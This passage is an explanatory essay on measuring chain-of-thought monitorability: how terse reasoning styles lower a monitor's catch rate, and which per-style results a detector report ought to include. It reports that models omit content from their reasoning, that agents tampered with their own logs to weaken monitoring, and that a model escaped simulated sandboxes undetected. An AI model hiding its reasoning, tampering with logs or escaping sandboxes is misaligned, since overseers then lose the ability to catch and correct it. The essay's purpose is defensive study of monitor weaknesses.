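None of the eight tasks directly measures control of substance. A model can leave out a word and still make the same claim, or write in Spanish and still admit to cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to measuring this by asking models to omit specified content from their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models did this more successfully than earlier ones but still struggled when their traces ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. However, the omission tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use.

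AISI also measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This matters for style because a model that needs written steps can shorten its trace only so far before it starts getting answers wrong, and Astra can leave out much more than earlier models could. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, reports that some of the properties are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

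Overall control scores have also risen, at least at OpenAI. The news site Forkast gives 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Without separate results for each task, this could mean that Astra is much better at formatting, at leaving things out, or at both. But in October 2026, Cheng wrote that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still had more control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because the benchmark didn't exist when it came out.

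In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues studied what changes two indirect measures of monitorability: a model's control over its trace and its ability to reason without one. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Models reason better without a trace when the base model predicts text more accurately, and some changes in architecture also help. These are all ordinary ways to build a better model, so a developer could weaken a monitor without training against it. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

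### What an average leaves out

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of misconduct when the model writes in its usual style and 60% when it writes tersely. If a share q of the misconduct traces are terse, the overall catch rate is

(1 − q) × 95% + q × 60%.

When a tenth of the traces are terse, the monitor catches 91.5% of misconduct. If the next model always writes tersely, the same monitor catches only 60%, and the share it misses rises from 8.5% to 40%.

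The share q has to come from the misconduct traces, not from all traces. If a model tends to write less when it cheats, half of its misconduct traces might be terse even if only a tenth of all its traces are. The catch rate would then be 77.5%. A test set built by asking a model to misbehave may have the wrong share, because the model may write differently when it misbehaves unprompted.

The catch rate also doesn't show why the monitor does worse on terse traces. It may give lower suspicion scores to every terse trace, honest or not, in which case a lower threshold for terse traces would restore much of the catch rate. Or it may be unable to tell honest terse traces from dishonest ones, in which case no threshold would help. Calculating the AUROC separately for each style would show which explanation is right. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, uses the same score as Yan and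 colleagues, the catch rate multiplied by the share of honest cases cleared. If the monitor clears 95% of honest traces in both styles, this score is 0.90 for the usual style and 0.57 for the terse one.

### What a detector's report should contain

Each of these problems calls for a particular result in the detector's report, and the earlier experiments supply a few more.

| What to report | Mistake it helps prevent |
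|---|---|
| Catch rate and false alarms for each style | Taking a good average as a sign that every style is safe |
| The worst style tested, with the number of cases | Overlooking a rare style that could become common |
| The same traces in several styles | Blaming the style when the terse cases were simply harder |
| Sound and corrupted traces in each style | Mistaking a score that never moves for a robust one |
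| A text baseline on the same cases | Assuming that high accuracy requires following the reasoning |
| The exact model and prompt tested, and the date | Relying on results for a model that no longer exists |

For monitors, the equivalent of a corruption test is a pair of traces in the same style, one with misconduct and one without.

Finding a monitor's catch rate on its worst style takes more data than finding its average catch rate. With 100 terse cases, a measured catch rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. Picking the lowest of many results also tends to make the monitor look worse than it is. If a monitor catches 90% of cases in each of ten styles, and the test has 20 cases per style, the lowest of the ten results will average about 79% by chance. Testing the apparent worst style again on new cases would correct this.

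Restyled pairs should show how many verdicts change in each direction. Here is an invented result for 200 misconduct traces, each in its usual style and in a terse version:

| | Terse version caught | Terse version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Usual version caught | 118 | 72 |
| Usual version missed | 2 | 8 |

The catch rates are again 95% and 60%, but now the cases are identical, so difficulty can't explain the gap. If the split had been 40 to 38 instead of 72 to 2, the two catch rates would have been almost equal even though the style changed many verdicts. Someone also has to check that the terse versions still contain the evidence, because the 72 might just be cases where the editor deleted the incriminating sentence.

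A text baseline is most useful when its results are also broken down by style. Suppose a word-counting classifier matches the monitor, catching about 95% of the usual traces and 60% of the terse ones. The monitor may then be relying on much the same words. If the classifier catches only 30% of the terse traces while the monitor still catches 60%, the monitor is probably using more than word counts, though not enough to catch terse traces as reliably as the usual ones.

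Davies and Bearman propose a broader disclosure for traces. They arrange five conditions for successful monitoring in a chain and give each an indicator. When several indicators fail together, the earliest in the chain shows where monitoring first failed. One condition is that the monitor catches harm, and Davies and Bearman list weak monitors among the threats to it. A monitor that depends on style would fail at this condition. An overall catch rate could miss this weakness, so it would be useful to report results by style too. Developers could also follow Van Deventer and colleagues' advice to publish control scores for each task as well as for each group of tasks, which would help predict which styles a new model might adopt.

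When the detector is retested after a model update, the test should use traces from the updated model, not restyled versions of old ones. A new system prompt may also call for a retest, since instructions can change the writing as much as training does. If developers use the detector's score as a reward, they would need to sample traces throughout training, not just before it, and have them assessed by people or by a check that isn't part of the reward.

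### Reasons to expect less trouble

Models might rarely change their style unless something pushes them to. Most evidence that they can do so deliberately comes from tests in which researchers asked them to. OpenAI says Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but that this finding rests largely on tests in which the model was told to do so. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent. METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that the agents had successfully altered that reasoning.

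Some results from training are reassuring as well. In a run comparable to Google's but without visibility of the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. OpenAI investigated cases in which it had accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning and concluded that this probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Google's run did show an effect, so the amount and type of pressure probably matter.

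Training can also push in the other direction. Anwar and colleagues added a reward for traces that help to predict the model's output. For an output o, a trace z and a prompt x, it is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log(average of π(o | z′, x) over a group of traces z′),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 on average across the group, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. The researchers report that this prevented the model from disguising its reasoning even when they trained it against a monitor. The reward doesn't favour any particular style, however, so the traces could be informative and still look unfamiliar to an existing monitor.

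The absence of deliberate pressure is also only partly reassuring, because Anwar and colleagues found that traces can become uninformative without any pressure. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as saying that, in its standard evaluations, Astra's traces contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. A developer who sees no sign of deliberate evasion would still have to retest the monitor.

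Another objection is that developers can check what a model does instead of what it writes. Confident phrasing doesn't affect an exact check of a final answer, and a log records which files an agent deleted, however the agent described its plan. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) accordingly defines monitorability in terms of actions, outputs and any other available evidence. But these checks miss a lot, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

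AISI's tests suggest that actions are also becoming harder to monitor. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Prose style can't explain the escapes it missed, because the monitor never received the models' reasoning.

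Combining a trace monitor with an action monitor would still help. Suppose an action monitor catches half of all misconduct, whatever the style of the trace, and its misses are independent of those of the trace monitor in the invented example. Together they would miss 2.5% of misconduct in the usual style and 20% in the terse style, compared with 5% and 40% for the trace monitor alone. Misconduct would still go undetected eight times as often in the terse style. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since misconduct that is hard to spot in a trace may also be hard to spot in the actions.
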